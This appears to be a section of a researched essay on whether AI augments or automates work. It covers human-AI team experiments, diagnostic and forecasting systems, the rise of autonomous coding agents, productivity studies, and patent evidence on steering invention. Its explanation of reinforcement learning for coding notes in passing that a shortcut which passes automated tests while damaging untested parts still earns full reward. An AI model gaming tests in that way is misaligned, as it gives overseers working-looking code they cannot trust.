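Only 54 of the update's 451 experiments measured the AI alone, so most research on working with generative AI cannot detect complementarity. Smaller experiments also reported larger gains over people alone, so the figure of 0.53 may be too high. The automation adds some uncertainty too. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI agent, built on a different company's model, agreed with 83 per cent of the decisions about which papers to include after a full reading. The update accepts only peer-reviewed papers, so many of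 the AI systems in it are probably older than those in use by late 2026.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that the typical experiment gives people no chance to learn. They reexamined the 74 papers in the 2024 review and found that most studies had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice. Only 10 told participants whether their answers had been right. Teams tended to lose without that feedback (g = −0.17) and gain with it (g = 0.12). The contrast was sharper when the AI explained its answers (g = −0.31 without feedback and 0.30 with it).

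This is a fair criticism, because people at work usually have more than 30 cases in which to learn where a machine goes wrong. But the evidence for the gains comes from few studies, none of which gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. Berger and colleagues could track people's learning from case to case in three studies. When there was useful information to learn from, participants came to agree more with an AI that was better than they were. Agreeing more brings the team's score closer to the AI's, but the team can outscore the AI only if people also learn which of its answers to reject.

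### Doctors, forecasters and mathematicians in 2026

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. They question a simulated patient, order tests, weigh each test's cost and debate the diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the results, and Park Jeong-min's report for the South Korean news site iNews24 (2026) gives the details. The system correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. General physicians were right 22 per cent of the time without reference materials and 36 per cent with textbooks and internet searches. On emergency admissions, the system scored 80 per cent and physicians scored 47 per cent.

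Microsoft describes MAI-DxO as a tool that helps medical staff, but its reported results compare the system with physicians and include no score for physicians using it. A physician who accepted every diagnosis would go from 36 to 83 per cent, easily beating physicians working alone. To beat the system alone, the physician would have to correct its wrong diagnoses at nearly five times the rate of spoiling its right ones. General physicians may not be able to do that with such cases. Specialists might, but none took part, although a specialist or a team would normally handle patients like these. The physicians also worked individually, according to Syzov's report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026).

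An earlier trial, in 2024, tested doctors and a machine as a team. Ethan Goh and colleagues randomly gave half of 50 American physicians access to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, while they worked through written cases. The physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points more than the physicians without it. The physicians gained almost nothing from using a model that diagnosed better than they did, so the team barely passed even the first comparison. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where it would be useful to record the system's own diagnosis beside the doctor's final one.

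Forecasters are much closer to the machines. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, which it calls bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is statistically a tie. They had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in the spring of 2026. The questions change each season, but the fall is too large for that to explain. Four of the professionals still beat every bot individually.

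Bots have also done well in open contests, and Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, concludes that they now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with top forecasters, and now thinks they are close. (De Neufville has since been working with an AI forecasting company.)

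Metaculus's comparison was also between separate teams, with no score for professionals and bots combined. That is a missed opportunity, because two equally good forecasters are often more accurate together. Suppose neither is biased, the machine's typical error is m, the person's is h, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. A weighted average of their forecasts beats the machine alone if

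ρ < m / h

When the person's and the machine's forecasts are equally good and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, a simple average of the two has a mean squared error 20 per cent lower than either forecast alone. If the machine improves until the person's typical error is twice as large as the machine's, and the correlation is 0.4, the person still adds something. But the best weighted average gives the person's forecast a weight of only 6 per cent and has a mean squared error only about 1 per cent lower than the machine's alone, a gain so small that an employer would soon stop paying for it.

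Berger and colleagues note that complementarity, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone, is well documented when researchers combine their separate judgments statistically. The losses arise mainly when a person sees the AI's answer and decides what to do with it. A team can therefore fail because of how it combines its judgments, even when its members know different things.

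The available test of people and machines forecasting together is small and old. *PREreview of Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, by Chocolate Lobster (a pseudonym), Huang and colleagues (2026), reviews an experiment from April 2023. Ninety-seven researchers and a set of trained software agents traded on whether 30 scientific findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the studies. Markets that mixed people and agents matched or outperformed those with agents alone. But the agents relied on 41 measured features of each claim and its paper, such as its statistics and authors, and were far simpler than the bots of 2026.

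Human forecasters may remain useful for longer on unusual questions. Alexander's example is a conditional forecast, such as how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. If the Democrats lose, nobody learns the right answer, which makes it harder to train or test a machine.

Language models can now solve important open problems in mathematics, which helped change de Neufville's mind. A published proof seldom shows how much the mathematicians contributed. They may have chosen a problem that was ready to be solved, suggested the decisive approach or only started the program. To measure the value of their guidance, a laboratory would have to run the same model on the same problems with and without it, using equal computing time, and count the solutions. Mathematics suits such a test unusually well because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language.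 People still have to check that the formal statement expresses the problem they meant to solve.

### What people may do when they no longer raise the score

Defenders of a continuing human role reply that scores leave out much of what people contribute. An (2025), in *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?*, argues that people define the problem, judge the quality of the answer and steer the machine towards a better one. To the objection that future AI may need no guidance, An answers that "optimization still requires values". The paper's evidence is thin, consisting of informal observations of 10 to 20 colleagues at one software company, but the argument does not depend on it, because someone still has to decide which goals are worth reaching, however good machines become at reaching them.

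Choosing goals puts people in charge of an autonomous machine, but it does little for augmentation. Shakey's operator also set the goal and then watched. This role requires none of the tools that Engelbart wanted for people doing the work themselves, and it may not require many people either.

Checking gives people more to do, but it is useful only if they can tell good answers from bad ones. An's paper argues that experts can do this but novices often cannot. With the hotel reviews, people who were worse than the AI lowered its accuracy by overruling it. A checker could avoid some of that damage by sending doubtful answers back for another look instead of replacing them, though this takes more time. Checking can be much easier than doing the work, as with a formal proof, or harder than it looks, as with a fluent translation. The need for human checkers may therefore end at different times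 in different jobs.

Responsibility is the reason for keeping a person involved that depends least on performance. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that improvement over the person alone is the right measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, or where an AI does not share human values. A hospital may want a doctor to answer for each diagnosis because patients can question a doctor and courts can hold one to account. But Shneiderman's objection from 1997 still applies: people cannot really take responsibility for a system they cannot predict. If the doctor would do best never to overrule the machine, having the doctor sign the diagnosis makes someone legally answerable but adds no medical judgement.

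The second comparison measures how much accuracy is lost when people keep control. In the hotel experiment, leaving the decision to people meant four fewer correct answers in every hundred. A hotel website might find that loss too large, while a court deciding who goes to prison might accept a larger one to keep a judge in charge. Society can keep people in such roles for as long as it is willing to accept the loss, but the loss grows as the machines improve, and a company that gives up the human role gains an advantage over one that keeps it.

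## Coding assistants become autonomous agents, 2021 to 2026

Programmers were among the first professionals to go from consulting a language model to handing it whole tasks. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where developers store and share code, moved its Copilot assistant most of the way from augmentation to autonomy in four years. The version it previewed in 2021 suggested the next few lines as a person typed. In May 2025 GitHub launched an agent under the same name that took a written task, worked alone on a remote computer and returned code for someone to approve.

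### From the next line to the whole task

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) sorts AI coding tools into three generations, starting with autocomplete. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text it is given. Copilot sent the code around the cursor to such a model and displayed the continuation. The programmer pressed a key to accept it or kept typing. The early model could take in only a few thousand tokens at once, a small part of a large project.

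Chatbots helped programmers with a wider range of tasks. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, programmers pasted code into it, asked what was wrong and pasted the answer back. In September 2023 Copilot and a rival editor, Cursor, put a chat window beside the code, which gave the model direct access to the project, though the programmer still decided what to change.

The second generation, which Demirer and colleagues call sync agents, arrived in early 2025. A sync agent searches the project, edits several files, runs the tests and tries again if they fail, while the programmer watches and approves the changes. Async agents, the third generation, work for long periods with nobody watching. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can work either way, so the difference now depends more on how closely a person supervises than on the software.

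Agents needed a much longer context, the text a model can take into account at once. Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026) reports that the company's model could accept up to a million tokens by July 2026. That leaves room for many files and a record of everything the agent has already tried.

They also needed tools. A language model only produces text, so developers surround it with a program called a harness, which gives the model a list of commands it may use. When the model writes a command in the required format, the harness runs it, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. An agent might repeat this loop to search for a function, read the file, change a line, run the tests and read the error message.

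Reinforcement learning made models better at choosing the next step. A laboratory collects programming tasks that come with automatic tests and has the model attempt each one several times. In one common method, the training program gives every attempt a score:

advantage = reward − average reward for that task

Suppose two of eight attempts pass the tests and receive a reward of 1, while the other six receive 0. The average is 0.25, so the successful attempts score +0.75 and the failures −0.25. The training program adjusts the model to make the steps in the successful attempts more likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, so the laboratory needs a steady supply of problems that the model solves only some of the time. Because the tests alone determine the reward, nobody has to read the attempts, but a shortcut that passes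 the tests and damages something they do not cover also receives the full reward.

Programming is one of the easier kinds of office work to automate because code can be tested automatically. Engelbart, however, saw this ease of testing as a reason to augment programmers first.

### What the agent took from the assistant

Copilot's agent reused the language model and the connection to GitHub, but it also depended on tools that programmers had developed over decades to work together. These tools gave the agent a way to receive instructions, test its work and hand it over for checking. Developers save their work in sets of changes called commits, so they can undo a mistake. They describe jobs to be done in "issues" and submit finished work as a pull request, which colleagues inspect before adding it to the project. A person starts GitHub's agent by assigning it an issue, as they would assign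 one to a colleague, and the agent hands back a draft pull request.

Copilot probably helped agents spread quickly, because it had already brought language models into programmers' editors and persuaded employers to pay for them. But agents could probably have been built without it, because tool use and reinforcement learning did not depend on autocomplete, and AI laboratories wanted both for many other tasks.

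Demirer and colleagues define two ways a tool can help at any stage of the work. It augments the programmer if each hour of the programmer's own effort produces more. It partly automates the stage if it produces the output itself but a person has to review it. By these definitions, autocomplete only augments the writing of code. A sync agent partly automates writing and editing files and augments the later steps, while an async agent can partly or fully automate everything up to the pull request.

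They add that the difference between augmentation and partial automation is "largely semantic". If using the AI cost nothing, both would multiply what a person produces in an hour, whether that hour went to writing or reviewing. This equivalence strongly illustrates the case for scepticism about augmentation-first paths. In this model, the major change comes with full automation, when the output no longer needs review and the person is no longer needed.

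### Who delegates

Anthropic publishes an Economic Index of how people use its Claude models. An AI classifier sorts conversations into five types. Anthropic counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over a complete task, such as translating a document, or mainly sends back corrections, such as asking for a more casual email. It counts a conversation as augmentation if the user works through a task with Claude, learns about a subject or asks Claude to check work the user has done.

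In the first edition of Anthropic's *Economic Index*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) classified 57 per cent of conversations with Claude as augmentation and 43 per cent as automation. Software development was the largest use, at 37 per cent. By September 2025, according to the index, the share of conversations in which users handed over a complete task had risen from 27 to 39 per cent. Users were also asking for new programs more often and for debugging less often. But in the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) found that augmentation had increased slightly since November 2025, both in its chat product and in the API, which other companies' software uses to call Claude.

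The apparent reversal may only reflect a change in where people worked. The Decoder, a news site, reported that coding was moving from the chat product to the API, where Claude Code made up a growing share. Suppose users delegate 75 per cent of 40 coding chats and 30 per cent of 60 other chats, or 48 per cent overall. If half of the coding chats move to another product, the rate among the remaining 80 chats falls to 41 per cent, although nobody has changed their habits. Anthropic also noted an influx of casual users, and new kinds of traffic were changing the API's figures too.

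In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) used a different measure, which rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code scored higher than the chat product and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, on 26 of 31 kinds of output, and 0.37 points higher on average. About two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more of the same kind of task. The median chat that produced a blog post involved 13 exchanges between user and model, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. Claude Code more often ran on Anthropic's strongest models, but a gap of 0.26 points remained when both products used Sonnet. Product design may therefore affect how much people delegate, although people who want to delegate may also be more likely to choose Claude Code.

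The Index has other weaknesses. It covers only one company's customers, and that company designs the classifier. It counts conversations, so hours of work by an agent may count the same as a request for a recipe. Correcting a draft several times counts as automation, though many people would call it collaboration. The label also leaves out what people do with the result, such as when someone delegates making a chart and then spends the afternoon thinking about it.

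Anthropic linked usage data to survey responses from about 9,700 people. Those who delegated most to AI were the most optimistic about their pay and their chances of finding a new job. They reported learning as much as other users, but people are poor judges of whether they are losing a skill. Over half of respondents hoped to have meaningful work alongside AI in ten years' time, and just over half hoped AI would take over the tedious parts of their jobs. The sample left out infrequent users and was only 12 per cent women, so it does not represent the general public well.

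Agents leave traces in public code, which provide some evidence from outside Anthropic. *Agentic Much? (2026)* studies how far agents have spread on GitHub, using signs such as commits that list an agent as co-author. In February 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, put Claude Code's share of GitHub commits at about 4 per cent. Such counts miss private projects and any agent whose user removes its name.

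### Are programmers faster?

Early field experiments suggested that coding assistants made developers more productive. Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate that autocomplete raised productivity by about 26 per cent. In a later trial, in early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks they planned to do on their own projects. METR randomly allowed AI for some tasks and forbade it for the others. Tasks with AI took 19 per cent longer, with a plausible range of 2 to 39 per cent, yet the developers believed that AI had made them 20 per cent faster. They knew their projects extremely well, which left less for an assistant to add, and the tools soon improved.

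METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI now cut task times by an estimated 18 per cent among the ten developers who had taken part before and by 4 per cent among the newcomers, but neither result ruled out a slowdown. METR considers these figures unreliable. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers lost less money by refusing. The missing people and tasks were probably those that AI helped most, so the true gain was probably larger. Task times had also become harder to measure, because developers worked on something else while an agent was running.

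Other estimates are much higher but rest on weaker evidence. In May 2026, people surveyed by METR thought AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 a year later. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest answers of any group. According to a METR note from February, even a tenfold time saving on AI tasks would not mean ten times the value, because people choose tasks that suit the AI, and some of these are pleasant extras they would otherwise have skipped.

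Anthropic has reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, calculates from this that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's total output, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company for 28 months. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. The study compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI, and used colleagues whose AI use had not changed to control for company-wide trends.

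Developers reached the target in the tenth month. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a person started using AI, then kept growing with use. After allowing for everything else that changed each month, He and colleagues credit AI with an increase of about 46 per cent by April 2026. The raw doubling also includes trends they could not attribute to AI. Two stricter methods gave average effects of 14 and 18 per cent, small enough to be due to chance, though the researchers think these methods understate a gain that builds over time.

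The typical pull request grew, so the developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Most of the burden fell on the people who reviewed the code.

| | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines changed in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
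| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Reviewers each handled about twice as many pull requests, and most of the additional human reviews were approvals without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This suggests that sudden failures did not become more common, but it would not show whether the code was becoming harder to understand. The company paid for unlimited AI use, and monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. Adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in newer parts of the company's code but by only 12 per cent in older parts, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

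### More code, slightly more software

Demirer and colleagues examined whether people received more useful software, which pull request counts do not show, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table gives output after adopting all three generations of tools, as a multiple of what it would have been without them.

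| Measure of output | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

They attribute the decline to human work at the later stages, such as design, review and coordination. In their model, if the previous stage delivers A times as much as before and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage rises by a factor of

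[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how much the stage depends on what it receives, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily extra code can make up for limited human effort. Substitution is easy when σ is above 1 and impossible when it is 0. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, twice as much code raises output at the next stage by 21 per cent. Ten times as much raises it by 26 per cent, and an unlimited amount would raise it by hardly any more. Several such stages in a row can turn an enormous increase in code into a modest increase in releases.

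The code and the human work that follows it are complements in a sense, since the code is worth little without that work. This lasts only as long as people do the work, and the bottleneck gives employers a strong reason to automate it. The company that He and colleagues studied was giving most reviews to AI within months.

There are other possible explanations besides human bottlenecks. AI may write wordier code, and some of it may be for projects nobody needed. In four app marketplaces, more new apps appeared, but total use of apps in their first three months did not rise. Quartz (2026) notes that code may ship weeks or months after it is written, and that async agents were new when the data ended. The study covers public projects and app stores, so it misses software that companies write for themselves. Daniotti and colleagues (2025) used another method and found a similar contrast. They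 estimated that AI wrote 29 per cent of Python functions in the United States but raised programmers' quarterly output by 3.6 per cent, with nearly all of the gain going to experienced programmers.

### Scoring the machine alone

Developers usually judge coding models by giving them tasks to complete without help. In SWE-bench, a test that Princeton researchers introduced in 2023, the model receives a project and a description of a fault, and automatic tests check whether the model has fixed the fault. METR's best-known measure is how long a task can be, in human working time, for a model to complete it half of the time. Like Turing's game, both test the model without a human partner.

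Customers and investors compare scores on such tests, so laboratories try to raise them. Tasks that a computer can mark also suit reinforcement learning, which makes autonomous work easier to train as well as to measure. Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models* quotes another developer's admission that its model's benefits were "less clear" when people worked with it interactively, and that long autonomous runs brought out its coding ability better. This one example does not prove that benchmarks were the cause, but one would expect this result from a model trained mainly to work alone.

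Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, argued that building AI to imitate people encourages companies to replace them, while augmenting people creates new capabilities and leaves workers able to bargain for a share of the gains. In 2025 Andreas Haupt and Erik Brynjolfsson applied this argument to testing. According to *UpBench (2025)*, a paper about a benchmark of real paid work, they proposed "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI systems solve tasks together.

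Centaur evaluations are expensive. To detect a rise in success from 50 to 55 per cent reliably, an experimenter needs about 1,600 attempts in each of two groups. If each attempt takes two hours and participants earn the $50 an hour that METR paid, wages alone come to $320,000. By contrast, a laboratory can test an unaided model overnight and repeat the test after every change. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans (2026)* concludes that the difficulties can be overcome and that centaur evaluations are worth the effort.

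Deciding what to reward is harder. If an evaluation scores only the team's performance, a laboratory can raise the score by building a model that does everything while the person watches. The evaluation would have to reward complementarity instead, which means also scoring the person and the AI alone. Even then, a model that got better at working alone could score worse, because it would leave the person less to contribute. People's opinions are not a safe substitute for scores. *UpBench* cites an experiment in which letting people give feedback reduced their trust in a system even when its accuracy improved.

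### Companies that declare for one side

Thinking Machines Lab is the best-funded new company that says it aims to augment people. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded it in 2025. Bloomberg's *Murati's Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) reported that June that the company had raised close to $2 billion. According to Contrary Research, it then lost three of its six co-founders to a competitor. Humans&, whose founders came from companies including Anthropic, xAI and Google, raised $480 million in January 2026 to build AI that helps people work with one another. It did not yet have a product.

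Three AI researchers founded Mechanize in 2025 to automate all work, and they say nobody can steer technology away from this for long. The company sells training environments, which are simulated, automatically graded jobs that AI laboratories use for reinforcement learning. Any contribution it makes therefore appears in its customers' models rather than under its own name. Mechanize has raised far less than the two augmentation companies, but the largest laboratories are also building autonomous agents, with much bigger budgets.

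Thinking Machines' *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, published in July 2026, argues that people should keep shaping the AI that works with them because much useful knowledge is local and unwritten, like the knowledge a shopkeeper uses to rearrange a display. The essay criticises METR's measure for ignoring what people and machines can do together. It also concedes that "what a machine does reliably on its own, it should do", and that machines may not need people in chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and nothing is hidden.

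The company's first product, Tinker, which The Decoder dates to October 2025, lets developers retrain open models. The company's clearest attempt at a different capability is the interaction model it previewed in May 2026. Licklider had wanted computers to work at the speed of conversation. An ordinary chatbot waits for the user to finish before it replies, but the interaction model processes sound and video and produces output in slices of a fifth of a second, so it can listen, watch and speak at once, and can interrupt the user. When a question needs longer thought, it passes the work to a second model in the background and keeps talking.

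In the company's tests, its model could count exercise repetitions aloud from a video or correct someone's speech as they talked, while OpenAI's and Google's live models mostly stayed silent or answered wrongly. The company's model also scored 77.8 on an outside test of handling interruptions and background speech, compared with 54.3 for the best competitor. But on a test of reasoning in spoken conversation, OpenAI's model scored 48.5 per cent when it had time to think, compared with 43.4 per cent for the company's model. The most striking results come from tasks that the company designed or adapted itself, chosen because they require what its model can do. The company also acknowledges that research prototypes elsewhere decide when to respond to a video, though mostly in text.

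The company's later releases look much more like those of its competitors. It trained Inkling, its first open model, to work inside many agent harnesses, and showed the model retraining itself to write without the letter "e". Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) lists "agentic coding and autoresearch" first among the new model's capabilities and credits its progress partly to a large reinforcement learning run. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) found the largest gains on work that agents do alone. On one test of automating tasks, the new model scored 46 per cent, up from 5 per cent for the previous small model. Later in November, Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) presented a model small enough to run on a laptop and again listed scores on unaided coding tests near the top.

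Even customers who intend to stay in charge have reasons to want such abilities, since a collaborator that cannot finish a job is of limited use. The company's commitment to augmentation is clearer in the control it gives users, who can download Inkling and change it, but several Chinese companies offer the same freedom without promising to augment people. The interaction model is better evidence that a commitment to augmentation can lead a company to build something different. That difference may not last, because OpenAI and Google already sell live voice models and could train them to interrupt. A model that can monitor a scene and detect when to act would also be at least as useful in a robot working alone.

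## Evidence from patents, wages and labour supply on whether invention can be steered

Thinking Machines is one company, and most of the earlier cases were single laboratories or programmes. Economists have studied thousands of inventions at a time to see whether changes in wages, the supply of workers or customers' demand alter what people invent. These studies give less detail than the individual cases, but they have comparison groups, which most of those cases lacked.

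### When a machine becomes worth inventing

In the theory of directed technical change, prices, wages and subsidies affect which kinds of technology people invent. An example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose it takes 100 hours to pick an acre of tomatoes by hand. A mechanical harvester could do the work for $120 an acre, but nobody has developed one, and doing so would cost $3 million. If farmers would use the design on 100,000 acres before something better came along, the developer has to recover $30 an acre. Inventing the harvester pays when

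w > (c + F/N) / h

Here w is the hourly wage, c the cost of running the machine on one acre, F the cost of development, N the number of acres and h the hours of hand-picking the machine replaces. The threshold is (120 + 30) / 100, or $1.50 an hour. At a wage of $1.40, farmers would use a harvester that already existed, but nobody could profit from inventing one unless the wage rose, for example to $1.60.

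Governments can change the same decision without altering wages. A payroll tax of 10 per cent raises the cost of a worker paid $1.40 to $1.54, enough to make the harvester profitable. A grant of $1 million towards development lowers the threshold to $1.40.

Expensive labour encourages only some inventions. San (2021), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, contrasts the tomato harvester with a new fertiliser. The harvester produces the same crop with fewer workers, so it is worth most when workers are scarce. The fertiliser produces a bigger crop with the same land and workers, so it is worth more when workers are plentiful.

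### After the braceros left

Starting in 1942, the Bracero programme let Mexican workers take seasonal jobs on American farms. In the 1950s it brought in about 335,000 people a year. The US government ended it in December 1964, mainly to improve pay and conditions for American farm workers.

Some crops lost far more of their workforce than others. Foreign workers did 55 per cent of the seasonal work on lettuce but only 2 per cent on tobacco. San compared 16 crops, using 2,563 American patents for harvesting and mowing from 1948 to 1985. A computer program assigned each patent to the first crop mentioned in its text. For every additional percentage point of foreign labour a crop had used, patents rose by 3.3 per cent after 1964. A difference of 16 points, typical of the spread between crops, corresponds to a rise of about 71 per cent, or nearly three more patents a year on an average of four.

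The increase in patenting began almost at once, peaked within four years and lasted at least 15 years. Its speed suggests that some machines were nearly ready and the shortage gave their inventors a reason to finish them. That alone would not explain why the increase lasted, because patenting would have fallen back once those machines were out.

San also looked at inventions for other farm tasks.

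| Kind of invention | Average share of the crop's labour | Change in patents for each additional point of foreign labour |
|---|---|---|
| Harvesting | 50% | +3.1% |
| Cultivating | 26% | +0.9%, which could be chance |
| Working the soil | 15% | −0.5%, which could be chance |

The theory predicts this pattern if inventions for labour-intensive tasks tend to save labour, and San had to assume that they do. Sixteen crops are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely, but its direction stayed the same in many checks. When San predicted each crop's use of braceros from how far from the Mexican border it grew and how many people of Mexican origin already lived nearby, the estimated effect was slightly larger.

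The government ended the bracero programme to help farm workers, but this steered invention by giving inventors a reason to replace them. Michael Clemens and colleagues found that ending the programme did not raise American farm workers' wages or employment. San found that farmland lost value in the counties that had relied on braceros most, so the new machines did not make up for the lost workers.

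### Ageing workforces and robots

A shortage of workers can also build up slowly. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue in *Demographics and Automation* (2021) that ageing makes factory labour more expensive, because people under about 55 do most manual production work. They compared 60 countries between 1993 and 2014, measuring ageing by the ratio of workers over 56 to those aged 21 to 55.

A rise of 10 percentage points in that ratio was associated with 1.6 more industrial robots per thousand workers, compared with an average increase of three across countries. By this estimate, if the United States had aged like Germany, the gap in robot adoption between the two countries would have been half as large. Acemoglu and Restrepo found a similar result when they predicted ageing from birth rates between 1950 and 1984, so robots could hardly have caused the ageing.

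Ageing countries also patented more robotics inventions. A 20-point rise in the ratio, about the difference between Germany and the United States, raised robotics patents by about 24 per cent relative to a country's other patents. This finding is less secure than the one about adoption. When Acemoglu and Restrepo allowed for the size of a country's manufacturing sector and its total patents, the estimate for all 69 countries with patent data fell by more than a third and could have been due to chance. The estimate held up among the richer countries.

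They found no such increase in patents for computers, software or pharmaceuticals. That makes the explanation more convincing, because it rules out a general burst of invention in ageing countries. It also limits what the study can show about AI, since a shortage of factory workers did not lead people to invent more software.

Ageing countries also exported their robots. Germany and Japan made more than 80 per cent of the robots installed worldwide in 2017. A country without a labour shortage could therefore buy machines that German and Japanese companies had developed in response to one. This would make it harder for any one government to keep automation out by discouraging its invention at home.

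### Sorting patents by their words

Neither study counted inventions that help workers. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) tried to count them among all American patents for inventions from 1920 to 2018. They compared the patents with two descriptions of each occupation: the Census Bureau's index of job titles, which they took to describe what an occupation produces, and a government dictionary of the tasks that workers perform. A patent counts as augmenting if it resembles the titles and as automating if it resembles the tasks, so it can count as both or neither.

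To measure resemblance, a program first reduces each text to its nouns and verbs. It then replaces every word with a long list of numbers, chosen so that words with related meanings have similar lists, and averages them, giving more weight to distinctive words. The similarity of two texts a and b is the cosine of the angle between their averages:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Suppose each text were represented by only two numbers. If a patent is (3, 4) and an occupation's job titles are (4, 3), their similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96. If the occupation's tasks are (5, 0), their similarity to the patent is 15 / 25, or 0.6. Autor and colleagues kept the most similar 15 per cent of pairs in each decade. If the cut-off were 0.8 in both comparisons, this patent would count as augmenting the occupation but not automating it.

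The method classes a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails as augmenting the occupation that includes nail technicians, and a 1979 patent for a wash-and-wear coat as automating the work of laundry workers. Both links are sensible, but neither invention has much to do with helping a person think. In this study, augmentation covers any invention that makes an occupation's output better, more varied or more useful, so a new product can qualify even if no worker uses it as a tool.

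A patent's wording is also an indirect sign of what the invention does to a job. San cites a 1973 patent for a grape harvester, a machine that replaces pickers, whose text does not contain "labor", "work", "job", "task", "save" or "replace". A search for those keywords would miss it. Matching by meaning could catch it, because grapes and harvesting appear in descriptions of farm work, but it might also catch improved secateurs, which help pickers rather than replace them. Autor and colleagues also used the dictionary's 1977 edition to classify patents from as late as 2018, by which time many office tasks had changed greatly.

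Occupations with many augmenting patents usually had many automating ones too. The correlation was 0.63 for 1940–1980 and 0.74 for 1980–2018, where 1 would mean the two always rose together. This may be because growing demand for an occupation's work attracts both kinds of invention. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation may also reflect limits in how they sorted the patents.

### What the two kinds of invention did to jobs

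The labels reflect a real difference. New job titles appeared about 2 per cent faster over a decade in occupations with 10 per cent more augmenting patents. Automating patents had no clear effect on new titles.

To test whether patents caused changes in employment, Autor and colleagues used breakthrough patents, which differed from earlier patents and resembled many later ones, to predict the flow of ordinary patents two decades later. They estimate that 10 per cent more augmenting patents raised an occupation's employment by about 0.36 per cent over a decade, while 10 per cent more automating patents reduced it by about 0.42 per cent. The losses from automation seem to have grown since 1980, while the gains from augmentation have not, though Autor and colleagues warn that their measures are too rough to establish this.

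They estimate that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 held jobs whose titles had entered the index since 1940. Some of this work existed before its title was listed. "Sommelier", for example, entered only in 2010.

These results concern what inventions do to jobs. The evidence on breakthroughs bears more directly on whether anyone can choose the inventions. A field with 10 per cent more breakthroughs had about 4 per cent more patents 20 years later, and earlier growth in patenting did not explain where the breakthroughs occurred. An early success can therefore influence a field for decades. But Autor and colleagues could use breakthroughs as a test only because nobody seems to have anticipated their timing, and that unpredictability would also make it hard for a government to produce one to order.

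### Patents for AI at work

Constantinides and Quercia (2025) concluded in *AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap* that automation dominates, based on their analysis of 24,758 AI patents filed over about a decade. Patents that build on existing technology mostly match predictable tasks, while more disruptive patents match mental and less predictable ones. Few patents of either type concern work that people do together. In health care, the largest group of patents covers automatic analysis of medical images, while fewer help staff plan a patient's treatment or keep a list of the patient's problems.

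Constantinides and Quercia do not report what share of the patents automate or whether it has risen, so their analysis cannot show a trend. The line between automating a task and aiding a worker is also debatable. Software that measures the arteries in a scan automates a task, but a cardiologist who uses the measurements to choose a treatment might well call it an aid. Patents are also a poor guide to the newest systems, because companies can keep software and training methods secret.

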